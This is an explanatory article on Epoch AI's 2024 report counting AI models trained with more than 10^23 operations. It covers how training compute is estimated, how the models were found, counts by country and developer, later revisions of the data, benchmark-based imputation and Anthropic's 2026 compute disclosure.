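# Epoch AI's "Tracking Large-Scale AI Models": the 2024 count of models trained with more than 10^23 operations

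## What the report is and how its authors found the models

*Tracking large-scale AI models*, by Robi Rahman, David Owen and Josh You, is a report and dataset on the AI models that took the most computation to train. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the development of AI, published it on 5 April 2024. The authors tried to find every model trained with more than 10^23 arithmetic operations. They found 81, and listed 86 more that may have passed that threshold but whose developers had disclosed too little to tell.

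Rahman and colleagues cite the 2023 US executive order on AI and the EU AI Act as their reason for compiling the list and keeping it current. Both tie duties to the amount of computation used to train a model, with thresholds of 10^26 operations in the order and 10^25 in the Act. Such rules make it useful to know how many models exceed a given threshold and who builds them. The list got its own public page, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024), in June 2024. It is now a subset of the general collection that Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) documents. That collection had grown to more than 3,700 models by November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

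### Training compute and the 10^23 line

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single step of arithmetic, such as one addition or one multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, the unit chip makers use for speed.

A model's compute total depends partly on convention. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's current guide to its database, counts the compute used for pretraining, the long first phase on general data, and for training any earlier model that the developers built on. Fine-tuning, a later phase that adapts a finished model, is recorded in a separate column. Experiments and abandoned runs are not counted, which leaves out much of the compute used in development. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that developing a model takes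 between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of the final training run, with a median of 2.2.

Regulators care about compute because more of it has generally produced better models. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, supports this by citing studies of scaling laws from 2020 and 2022, which measured how performance improves as models and their training data grow. A developer can also calculate compute before training starts, while nobody can determine a model's capabilities that early. However, compute only roughly predicts performance. Test scores follow compute closely within a family of models that share a design, but Epoch AI finds them less predictable across families with different designs and data, though still correlated with compute.

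Epoch AI describes its cutoff of 10^23 FLOP as roughly the compute scale of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The match is loose, since *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, gives 3.14×10^23 FLOP in its compute appendix, about three times the cutoff. One advantage of the cutoff is that it is a hundred times lower than the EU's figure, so the count includes many models well below a legal threshold.

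Rahman and colleagues estimate that training a model with 10^23 FLOP costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, based on cloud prices from December 2023 and the assumption that chips reach 30 to 50 percent of their rated speed. The NVIDIA A100, which trained several of the models discussed below, has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40 percent of that speed, it delivers about 1.25×10^14 FLOP per second, so 10^23 FLOP would take one chip about 220,000 hours, or a thousand chips about nine days.

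When the cloud provider AWS launched its machine with eight A100s, it charged $32.77 an hour on demand and $11.57 an hour with a three-year reservation, according to the trade article *AWS Enables 4,000-GPU UltraClusters with New P4 A100 Instances*. That is $4.10 or $1.45 per chip-hour. These are not December 2023 prices, but they should be a fair guide because AWS did not make its 33 percent cut to the on-demand A100 rate until June 2025.

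| Share of peak speed | Chip-hours for 10^23 FLOP | Cost, three-year reservation | Cost, on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 297,000 | $430,000 | $1.2 million |
| 40% | 223,000 | $320,000 | $910,000 |
| 50% | 178,000 | $260,000 | $730,000 |

The reservation column is probably more accurate. Cottier and colleagues asked cloud providers for quotes, found that list prices are negotiable, and chose the three-year rate as the closest to what a developer would pay even for a shorter commitment. They also estimated the cost of an actual training run, that of BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters. The run took 1,161,261 A100-hours at 150 trillion FLOP per second per chip, or 6.3×10^23 FLOP in total. From the project's grant and the final run's share of the project's energy use, they inferred a cost of about $1.2 million. Excluding salaries, that is about $190,000 per 10^23 FLOP,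 which is lower than any figure in the table but within the range that Rahman and colleagues give.

The price of the A100 has not changed much since. In 2026, AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists A100s at $1.475 per chip-hour in reserved blocks. At that price, 10^23 FLOP would cost about $330,000.

### Calculating a model's compute

When developers publish a model's training compute, Epoch AI records it. Often they don't, and it has to be calculated from either the size of the model and its training data or the hardware used to train it.

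The calculation from size needs two numbers. Parameters are the adjustable values inside a model; tokens are the words and pieces of words in its training text. For a language model,

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of FLOP per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, requires two calculations at every layer, one for the layer's own parameters and one for the error signal passed further back. Each takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so the backward pass adds 4. If the training data is repeated, the tokens are counted each time. In a "mixture of experts" model, which uses only some of its parameters on any given token, only the active ones count.

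The rule leaves out part of the attention mechanism, the component that relates the tokens of a text to one another. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, explains that this part typically takes less than 10 percent of the total compute.

Falcon-180B makes a good test, because its developers, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi, published nearly everything. TII's *Falcon-180B* model card gives 180 billion parameters and 3,500 billion tokens:

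6 × 1.8×10^11 × 3.5×10^12 = 3.8×10^24 FLOP

Rahman and colleagues list that same figure. The developers' own paper, *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023), reports 43,500 petaflop-days. A petaflop-day is 8.64×10^19 FLOP, so the total is again 3.8×10^24 FLOP. Of the two smaller Falcon models, only Falcon-40B counts as large-scale, since it took 2.4×10^23 FLOP and Falcon-7B took 6.3×10^22.

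Since the formula multiplies parameters by tokens, a model with few parameters can pass the 10^23 threshold if it is trained on enough text, and this has become common. Qwen3-1.7B has about a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens. *UberWeb* (2026) lists its training compute as 3.7×10^23 FLOP, which is more than GPT-3 used. Epoch AI uses "large-scale" to describe a model's training, which may not indicate the model's size.

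The hardware calculation is

training compute ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips achieve. It falls well short of 100 percent because chips wait for data from memory and from each other. Developers often don't report it, in which case the estimator has to guess. Epoch AI considers 30 to 50 percent typical of large runs, but to avoid this guess it prefers to calculate the number of operations from model size whenever it can.

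Falcon-180B shows how much the assumed chip utilization can affect an estimate. The Decoder's *Falcon 180B open-source language model outperforms GPT-3.5 and Llama 2* (2023) gives the training time as about 7 million chip-hours on A100s. At full speed that would be 7.9×10^24 FLOP, so the chips must have averaged about 48 percent of full speed to reach 3.8×10^24. An estimator who knew only the chip-hours and used the 30 percent that Sevilla and colleagues recommend for language models would have got 2.4×10^24, more than a third too low. That error wouldn't affect whether Falcon-180B belongs on a list with a cut-off at 10^23, but it would matter for a model close to the cut-off.

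Utilisation also does not always fall within the usual range. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a measured utilisation of 21 percent in steady pretraining on NVIDIA's newer B300 chips, and 18 percent once restarts are included. Assuming 40 percent for that run would have overestimated its compute about twofold, which is still within the factor of three that Epoch AI allows for estimates it labels "confident".

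Newer training methods have also complicated the rule of six. In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own attempts at a task and learns from their scores. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) keeps 6 FLOP per parameter per token for pretraining. For reinforcement learning, it adds 2 for generating the attempts and usually another 2 for running them through a reference model, for a total of 10. The Falcon figures cover only pretraining, so this doesn't affect them.

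### The search

Somebody has to find a model before either formula can be applied to it. Rahman, You, Owen and their colleague Ben Cottier collected candidates that looked big enough. You, Rahman and Bartosz Podkanowicz then estimated how much compute was used to train each one, and the count includes those above 10^23 FLOP.

Epoch AI's team began with benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, reasoning that the models trained with the most compute tend to score best. They used Papers With Code, a site that collected machine-learning papers with their code and hosted leaderboards for many benchmarks. The team examined the top-ranked model on every benchmark with more than 100 entries.

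That search would have missed a large model that never came first anywhere, so they also searched by size. They checked every model with at least 1 billion parameters on Papers With Code, and those with more than 100 downloads on Hugging Face, an online repository of downloadable models. The parameter cut-off was safe for language models. By the rule of six, a model with 1 billion parameters would have to be trained on about 17 trillion tokens to reach 10^23 FLOP. Falcon-180B, which its developers called the largest openly documented pretraining run in 2023, used 3.5 trillion. The download filter is harder to judge, since it could exclude a large model that few people wanted.

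The team next went through two leaderboards for language models, Chatbot Arena and Stanford's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM). Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of users, who chat with two models at once and pick the reply they prefer. The team took every model there that had probably used 10^23 FLOP. HELM ranks models on a wide range of tests. The Stanford centre behind HELM also keeps a table of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build, and the team went through that too.

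These methods favour work that people discuss in English. To correct for this, Epoch AI also searched the web in Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, French, German, Hebrew, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Persian, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Turkish and Urdu. It used the most popular search engine for each language: Baidu for Chinese, Yandex for Russian, Naver for Korean and Google for the rest. It searched for three to six AI keywords in each language and read the top 100 results from 2020 onwards for each keyword, or between 4,500 and 9,000 results in total.

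The team used Google Translate to put terms such as "chatbot", "trillion parameter" and "large AI model" into Chinese, then searched for them on Baidu. They noted every model mentioned in the results and looked into the compute of each, which turned up many large-scale models they had not known about. They also checked SuperCLUE and OpenCompass, two leaderboards that rank models on Chinese-language tests, for missing models. Rahman and colleagues do not report a similar result for the other fourteen languages. Their count for China therefore depends a good deal on this search, and a list built from English sources alone would have understated the country's activity.

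The team reviewed laboratory announcements less systematically, reading several years of blog posts and press releases from Anthropic, Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. It also followed newsletters and other platforms, and did not claim complete coverage. Searches of the scholarly literature found only large-scale models that the team already had. That is less surprising given that Papers With Code was itself an index of papers, but it is mildly reassuring that a separate route through the literature led to the same models. The report does not give the number of models found through each channel, so readers cannot use the overlaps to estimate how many the team missed.

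The team could certainly have missed some models. Companies that sell cybersecurity tools or business software rarely publish technical details, and Rahman and colleagues name Darktrace and McAfee as typical examples. It was also unclear whether some products used a new model. Salesforce's EinsteinGPT, for example, might have been the company's own model or an OpenAI model under another name. New releases would also keep coming, so the team automated the foreign-language search to cover five languages a month, or all fifteen every three months. This kind of search cannot find models that laboratories train but never announce, and the team says it does not know how many of those exist.

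## What the count found in 2024 and how the numbers have changed

The earliest of the 81 confirmed models, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, played the board game Go. DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, published them in 2017, and they used more than ten times as much training compute as any earlier model. No other model on the list passed 10^23 FLOP until 2020, when Google's chatbot Meena did, followed by GPT-3. The numbers then rose quickly. Rahman and colleagues count 21 models from 2022 and 42 from 2023, none of which played games.

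The report gives two figures for how many models exceeded 10^23 FLOP in 2020, 11 in the summary and two in the body. The lower figure matches the two models the report names, Meena and GPT-3. Eleven is too high even for a running total, which would have been four by the end of 2020. It is probably the running total at the end of 2021. Epoch AI's data page of October 2024 gives a running total of 32 for 2022, and subtracting the 21 models released that year leaves 11. But this calculation mixes two versions of the dataset, so the match could be a coincidence.

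### Types of model and their developers

Of the 81 models, 69 were language models and 5 were vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The remaining 7 used only audio, images or game data. The language category also includes models that write computer code and some that process protein sequences.

Uneven disclosure could have inflated the share of language models. Image generators, video generators and robotics systems were more common among the 86 unconfirmed models than among the confirmed ones, partly because companies such as Runway, which makes the video generator Gen-2, rarely describe their training data or hardware. The effect seems to have been small. Epoch AI found that 91 percent of confirmed models handled language in April, compared with 90 percent of confirmed and unconfirmed models together (198 of 221) in October 2024.

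Of the 81 models, 43 came from organisations in the United States, 19 from China and 6 from the United Kingdom. Another 10 came from other countries, and the remaining 3 were multinational collaborations.

All six British models were DeepMind's, including the two that played Go. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its own AI division, Google Brain, and Rahman and colleagues class the laboratory's models from then on as multinational. The merged laboratory, Google DeepMind, had two models on the list by March 2024, and counting them as British would have brought the British total to eight. After the merger, that total could grow only if another British developer passed the threshold.

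The report's subtitle gives the number of countries as 18, but only 11 appear in its figures. Besides the United States, China and the United Kingdom, these are France and the United Arab Emirates with two models each, and Israel, South Korea, Russia, Germany, Japan and Finland with one each. The missing seven could have come from the three multinational models, but two of those belong to Google DeepMind and add no new country, so the third, a collaboration, would have needed partners in all seven. Perhaps the subtitle also counts the unconfirmed models. Rahman and colleagues don't explain the difference.

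Companies developed 71 of the models on their own. Universities developed 2 alone and 6 together with companies, and government institutions developed 2. The government models are presumably Falcon-40B and Falcon-180B, since their developer, TII, is a government institute and the count includes exactly two models from the United Arab Emirates. Google, Meta, DeepMind, Hugging Face and OpenAI had the most confirmed models. Anthropic and the Chinese company Alibaba rank higher when unconfirmed models are included, so a ranking of confirmed models partly reflects how much each company publishes.

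Developers had described 53 of the 81 models, or 65 percent, in an academic format, though "Tracking Large-Scale AI Models" calls this slightly over half. Only 17 of the developers' papers had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference.

### Downloadable models and the largest proprietary ones

Anyone could download the trained weights of 38 of the 81 models. The first of these was Meta's OPT-175B, in May 2022, and Meta had released a dozen by the time of the report. Another 12 came from China, all of them language models trained on trillions of tokens of English and Chinese. Chinese developers released the weights of a larger share of their models (12 of 19) than developers elsewhere did (26 of 62).

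Downloadable models used less training compute than the leading models. About 86 percent of them used between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. The largest, Falcon-180B, used 3.8×10^24, which Rahman and colleagues describe as roughly a fifth of GPT-4's total. The list also included a model that used more compute than GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI's 2025 estimates put GPT-4 at 2.1×10^25 FLOP and Gemini Ultra at 5.0×10^25, thirteen times as much as Falcon-180B.

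The gap has changed a great deal since then:

| Date | Largest downloadable model | Largest model with an estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Falcon-180B, 3.8×10^24 | Gemini Ultra, 5.0×10^25 | 13 |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1-405B, 3.8×10^25 | Gemini Ultra, 5.0×10^25 | 1.3 |
| February 2025 | Llama 3.1-405B, 3.8×10^25 | Grok-3, 4.6×10^26 | 12 |

In July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1-405B, a downloadable model that nearly closed the compute gap with the largest proprietary models. It took ten times the training compute of Falcon-180B and about as much as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model. Seven months later xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reopened the gap with Grok-3. With so few developers training the largest models, one release can change the ratio tenfold, so the 2024 figure of a fifth was never a stable measure of how far downloadable models lag.

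### The count after April 2024

Some of Epoch AI's later totals include unconfirmed models and some do not. When Epoch AI opened its data hub in June 2024, it advertised over 180 large-scale models. That figure must have included unconfirmed models, because the confirmed total was still only 127 four months later. The comparable figure from the April report is 167, which also includes unconfirmed models. Comparing the 180 with the report's 81 confirmed models would wrongly suggest that the count had doubled in ten weeks.

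The count of downloadable models has the same problem. *Almost half of large-scale models have published, downloadable weights* (Cottier, You and Martemianova, 2024) reports 84 such models "with known compute" in June 2024, up from 38 in April. Those 84 are almost half of the total only if it includes unconfirmed models, which bring it to about 180. They would be about two thirds or more of the confirmed models alone.

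| Date | Confirmed | Unconfirmed | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 81 | 86 | 167 |
| June 2024 | not given | not given | over 180 |
| October 2024 | 127 | 94 | 221 |
| July 2025 | 201 | 126 | 327 |

The July 2025 figures come from the technology news site The Stack, which cited Epoch AI as having counted at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 possible ones. Those counts may already have been out of date. Epoch AI's chart of large-scale models by country, with data up to September 2025, has about 438 models released by mid-July and 453 in all. The chart includes every model with known or estimated compute above 10^23 FLOP, so some of the difference may also come from Epoch AI estimating compute for models it had previously left unconfirmed.

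According to the release dates in the chart, about 201 of the 453 models had come out by 31 March 2024, when the original count ended at 81. So of the 372 models added to the count since then, roughly 250 were new releases and 120 were older models that Epoch AI added or re-estimated later.

Some of those 120 models must have come from the unconfirmed list, but it had only 86 entries, so at least 34 or so were on neither list in April 2024. The original search missed roughly that many or more, although the team may have known about a few of them and placed them below the threshold. Counting rules may also have contributed. Rahman and colleagues left fine-tuned versions of other models out of their unconfirmed list, whereas a lightly adapted large model can now pass the threshold because the underlying model's compute counts. Slow coverage of minor models is normal for the database, because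 Epoch AI aims to add major models within two weeks but picks up others in periodic literature reviews.

Models can also drop off the list, as the two AlphaGo models seem to have done. *Number of large-scale AI systems released per year* (2025), a chart that the Oxford-based data site Our World in Data makes from Epoch AI's dataset, still began in 2017 when the site updated it in June 2025. By September, the site's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2017* (2025) had data only from 2019 onward, despite its title. Epoch AI's own chart by country starts with a single British model in October 2019, which the 2024 report did not count. If the AlphaGo models still qualified, the chart's running total should have started at three. Lower compute estimates would explain their absence, though Epoch AI may have just left out the early years.

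Models added after the report raise the count of releases for 2022 from 21 to about 31, and for 2023 from 42 to about 119. About 165 more models were released in 2024 and about 123 in the first eight months of 2025, a rate of nearly 180 a year. Releases therefore almost quadrupled in 2023 but rose by only about 40 percent in 2024. Rahman and colleagues were right that many more models were coming, but the later data give less support to their claim that the acceleration showed no sign of slowing. The 2025 figure will probably rise as Epoch AI finds more models from that year, as the 2023 figure did.

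### Countries in the later data

The additions changed the comparison between countries even more. The table compares the 2024 report with Epoch AI's later data, first for the same period and then up to September 2025. The chart stacks and smooths its lines, so the middle column could be off by one or two.

| Developer's country | April 2024 report | Later data, released by 31 March 2024 | Later data, released by September 2025 |
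|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 43 (53%) | 64 (32%) | 151 (33%) |
| China | 19 (23%) | 65 (32%) | 169 (37%) |
| United Kingdom | 6 (7%) | 6 (3%) | 9 (2%) |
| Other single countries | 10 (12%) | 33 (16%) | 61 (13%) |
| Multinational | 3 (4%) | 33 (16%) | 63 (14%) |
| Total | 81 | about 201 | 453 |

According to the revised data, China had already caught up with the United States in number of models when Rahman and colleagues reported an American majority. They had found fewer than a third of the Chinese models that Epoch AI now lists for the period, even though they searched Chinese sources more thoroughly than those in any other non-English language. They had found about two thirds of the American models, which were easier to find.

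The text above Epoch AI's chart has not changed since 2024 and still puts the American share at over half and the Chinese share at a quarter. The data no longer support this. Even if every multinational model had an American partner, the American share would be 47 percent. The text also lists 42 models for the United Kingdom, while the chart shows 9. The larger number probably includes collaborations, especially those of Google DeepMind.

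A country can have the most models in this count without training the largest ones. A model trained with just over 10^23 FLOP counts the same as Grok-3, which used more than four thousand times as much compute.

More countries now have at least one large-scale model. The original report named 11, while Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025), last updated in August 2026, covers 20 countries and territories. The additions include Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Canada, Switzerland and Ukraine. In this series, a model whose authors work in several countries can count towards each of them, so the national figures may add up to more than the number of models.

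### Models above 10^25 FLOP

Far fewer models pass 10^25 FLOP, which is a hundred times the 10^23 threshold. GPT-4 was the first, in March 2023. By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified over 30, and about two were announced each month on average during 2024. The full list, from Epoch AI's separate study of models at this scale, has 33 entries. It counts all versions of a model built on the same large training run as one, and it includes Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training.

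Epoch AI labels 9 of the 33 estimates high-precision, 14 low-precision and 10 speculative. Eight of the speculative entries, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no figure. Epoch AI included these because of how well they perform and how much hardware their developers own. A further 22 models probably fall below 10^25 FLOP, but Epoch AI could not confidently rule them out. If all of them were above it, the total would be 55.

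Late estimates also affect this count. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues named Anthropic's Claude 3 and OpenAI's video generator Sora as notable models they left out for lack of information. Both are now among the 33. Claude 3 Opus, the largest Claude 3 model, is estimated at 1.6×10^25 FLOP, a figure inferred from its test scores. Sora is listed without an estimate.

### The 10^26 projection

Rahman and colleagues projected that if training compute kept growing fourfold a year, the top models would pass 10^26 FLOP in 2024. At that rate, compute would grow from GPT-4's 2.1×10^25 FLOP in March 2023 to 10^26 around the end of April 2024. Starting from Gemini Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023, it would reach 10^26 in June, about half a year before the end of 2024.

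The projection still appears to have been wrong. In October 2024, Epoch AI believed that no model in its dataset had passed 10^26 FLOP and moved the expected date to "2024 or 2025". Its mid-2025 list contains no estimate above 3.8×10^25 FLOP for any model released in 2024 after Gemini Ultra. This evidence isn't conclusive, because OpenAI's o1 has no estimate and GPT-4o's is based on test scores. But GPT-4o's estimate would have to be too low by a factor of 2.6 for that model to have reached 10^26 FLOP.

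The first model known to have passed the mark is Grok-3. *Compute-intensive models*, Epoch AI's own table of entries, dates it to 17 February 2025 and lists 4.64×10^26 FLOP, an estimate based on the training time of a cluster of 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. Even if this were three times too high, Grok-3 would have used 1.5×10^26. Fourfold yearly growth from GPT-4 predicts about 3×10^26 for that month, so Grok-3 was above the trend. The projected date was off by seven weeks, but the projection's growth rate was about right over the two years from GPT-4. The increase came in one jump, after more than a year in which no model with an estimate exceeded Gemini Ultra.

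A companion forecast has been less accurate so far. Rahman and colleagues expected the top models to exceed 10^27 FLOP by 2026, over 1,000 times the compute of models at 10^24. In its 2026 summary of findings, Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, only slightly more than Grok-3. It also estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of four to six. Even at fourfold growth, a successor to Grok-3 would have passed 10^27 by late 2025. Either growth at the frontier has slowed or the developers of larger models have not published enough for anyone to estimate their compute.

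## Models with undisclosed compute, and what compute says about progress

In 2024, missing information already kept models as notable as Claude 3 and Sora off the main list, and the 86 unconfirmed models outnumbered the 81 confirmed ones. To make the unconfirmed list, Rahman and colleagues started with models in Epoch AI's database that were released in 2022 or later and had no known training compute. They removed fine-tuned versions of other models, as well as models with fewer than 3 billion parameters or fewer than 10 billion training data points. They then checked the rest by hand and dropped any that probably fell below 10^23 FLOP, judging by the training hardware or the model's capabilities.

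The size filters removed only models that were clearly below the threshold of 10^23 FLOP. By the rule of six, a language model that just passed both filters would have used 1.8×10^20 FLOP, less than a five-hundredth of the threshold. The total of 86 therefore depends mostly on the manual check, and Rahman and colleagues accept that some of these models may have used less than 10^23 FLOP. The parameter filter was unlikely to remove a model that belonged on the list, since a model that small would have needed more training text than Falcon-180B used to reach the threshold.

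The list of unconfirmed models includes none from before 2022, so a growth chart that combines it with the confirmed models will show a jump that year partly because of the cut-off date.

Some models could be missing from both lists. Rahman and colleagues had trouble with cybersecurity and business software, and also with chatbots whose makers did not say which model they used. Microsoft's Azure chatbots could have used a Microsoft model or GPT-4. Tako, ByteDance's chatbot for TikTok, almost certainly did not use GPT-4, but the authors could not tell how much compute or data had gone into it. YouChat and the writing service Rytr were easier because they used OpenAI's models. Since many products can share one model, the number of missing models is probably much smaller than the number of unexplained products. The lists could also be missing unannounced models, and the authors did not try to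 estimate how many organisations could have trained one.

Undisclosed compute probably makes the share of downloadable models look too high, because a company can keep everything about a proprietary model secret, while anyone can count the parameters of a model they have downloaded. Downloadable models made up 47 percent of the confirmed list, but the share would fall to 23 percent if none of the 86 unconfirmed models were downloadable. The true share was probably near 47 percent, since almost half the models in Epoch AI's June 2024 count were downloadable, and that count apparently included unconfirmed models.

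The effect on the compute frontier is more serious because developers have the most reason to be secretive about their largest models, and an unannounced model can only make the true frontier higher than the recorded one.

### Estimating compute from test scores

Epoch AI later found a way to put numbers on some undisclosed models. For its study of models above 10^25 FLOP, the one with 33 entries, Epoch AI inferred the compute of several language models from their benchmark scores. This is benchmark imputation, and it has four steps:

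1. Collect scores on tests such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions), both for models with known compute and for the models in question.
2. For each test, fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using only the models with known compute. The curve is S-shaped because weak models all score near the bottom and strong models all score near the top.
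3. Find the unknown model's score on the curve and read off the matching compute.
4. Take the median of the results across all the tests.

Training methods improve, so older models needed more compute to reach the same score, and a curve fitted to them would overestimate the compute used to train newer models. Epoch AI therefore used only models at least as compute-efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It also combined the estimates from the curve with other evidence when available, such as hardware details for Gemini Ultra.

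To test the method, Epoch AI removed models with known compute from the data and estimated their compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.0. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, for example, took 7.9×10^24 FLOP, but the method gave 1.5×10^25. That error is smaller than average, but it wrongly places the model above 10^25 FLOP. The same happened to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model when Epoch AI held out the whole Llama 3 family. The model took 6.3×10^24 FLOP, and the estimate was 2.0×10^25. The estimate was too high in five of the seven comparisons that Epoch AI published.

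With errors of this size, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both imputed at 1.6×10^25, could easily be below 10^25. The test may also understate the method's errors, because it covers only models whose developers published their compute, and developers who keep it secret may train more efficiently.

Epoch AI does not impute training compute from scores for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. This extra computation raises their scores without extra pretraining, so the estimate would be too high. Epoch AI also declined to impute compute for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, because it came out later than the other models and probably used better training methods.

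Imputed figures also can't be used as evidence of a relationship between compute and scores, because they are calculated by assuming one. Epoch AI advises users to filter them out of any analysis of that relationship.

Epoch grades every record in its main database by uncertainty. A "confident" record should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of about 30, each with 90 percent probability. The grade reflects the least certain of the compute, parameter and dataset figures, so the compute figure may be more certain than the grade suggests. If the only unknown is chip utilisation, the estimate should count as "confident".

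Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative record, because the estimate relies on secondhand reports about hardware and training time. A factor of 30 either side of the estimate of 2.1×10^25 operations gives a range from 7×10^23, about twice the figure for GPT-3, to 6×10^26, more than the estimate for Grok 4. The lower end is hard to believe. The separate list of models above 10^25 operations labels the same estimate "low-precision" rather than speculative.

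### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic gave outsiders a rare chance to check estimates of this kind. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a post by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, included the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. The post and a statement by another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, also discussed training compute. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and many with far less. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of both statements, adds that outsiders had often overestimated the figures. McCandlish later clarified that the total includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform*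 (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong.

The ceiling that Anthropic gives for most of its models is far below what the trend would suggest. If frontier training compute had grown fourfold a year from GPT-4's 2.1×10^25 FLOP, a frontier model in mid-2026 would have taken about 1.9×10^27, some twenty times that ceiling. Individual guesses were closer but still too high. Vladimir Nesov, who replied in the LessWrong thread, had guessed 3×10^26 for the Claude Opus 4 series and now guesses about a quarter of that.

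Epoch AI's estimates are harder to judge. Its mid-2025 list has Claude Opus 4 at 1.5×10^26 FLOP, with a probable range of 5×10^25 to 2×10^26. Anthropic's statement covers models released in 2026, so it does not directly contradict a figure for a 2025 model. But if most of the stronger models that followed took less than 10^26 FLOP, the lower half of that range now looks more likely. Epoch AI based its estimate partly on a comparison with competitors, suggesting that Opus 4 could be on the scale of GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. That comparison fails if Anthropic trains much more efficiently than the other companies. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish believes it does, though without access to the other companies' data. Epoch AI does not appear to have replied or revised its estimates by 5 December.

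Anthropic gave no figures for individual models, so Epoch AI could not add any to its dataset. The word "most" also allows for exceptions, and Nesov points out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, the Mythos and Fable series, having used more than 10^26 FLOP.

The disclosure barely affects the count of models above 10^23 operations, because 5×10^25 and 3×10^26 are both well above that threshold. It also helps explain why no known training run has reached 10^27, since at least one leading developer could compete using runs less than a tenth that size.

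### What a fixed amount of compute buys

Kaplan attributes the low figures to algorithmic progress, which has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. The term covers any improvement in design, data or training method that lets a developer reach the same performance with less compute. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10^26 FLOP.

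To measure this kind of progress, researchers need to compare models from different years, which is difficult because tests quickly become too easy. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale by fitting this equation to 1,324 scores:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 percent, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Two models that never took the same test can be compared through other models that share tests with each. Unlike imputation, the scale requires no assumption about compute.

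Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Earlier estimates were lower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of twofold to sixfold, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses threefold, from an earlier paper led by Ho. The table applies these rates to the compute needed to match GPT-4.

| Date | Twofold a year | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
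|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | 2.1×10^25 | 2.1×10^25 |
| March 2024 | 1.1×10^25 | 7.0×10^24 | 3.5×10^24 |
| March 2025 | 5.3×10^24 | 2.3×10^24 | 5.8×10^23 |
| March 2026 | 2.6×10^24 | 7.8×10^23 | 9.7×10^22 |

At the sixfold rate, a developer in March 2026 could match GPT-4, which had been the largest known model in 2023, with slightly less than 10^23 FLOP. The new model would cost a few hundred thousand dollars to train and would use too little compute to make Epoch AI's list. At the same rate, 10^26 FLOP in late 2026 would achieve as much as 3.6×10^27 FLOP would have two years earlier, so it is less surprising that such a run could produce a frontier model.

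These steady rates are a simplification. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer replacing an older design, the LSTM. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data. The paper estimates a total gain of about 3,360-fold over a decade, or 2.3-fold a year, compared with 22,000-fold in the earlier work by Ho. It also finds that the gains depend on scale and could be as small as 20-fold over the decade at 10^16 FLOP. Rates measured on the largest models may therefore overstate progress for a developer with a small budget.

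The share of recent progress that comes from algorithms also depends on how fast compute has grown. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts compute growth for the most compute-intensive models at about fivefold a year. Measured in logarithms, algorithms would then account for 53 percent of total progress if efficiency gains were sixfold, or 41 percent if they were threefold. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a higher guess of perhaps 60 to 80 percent.

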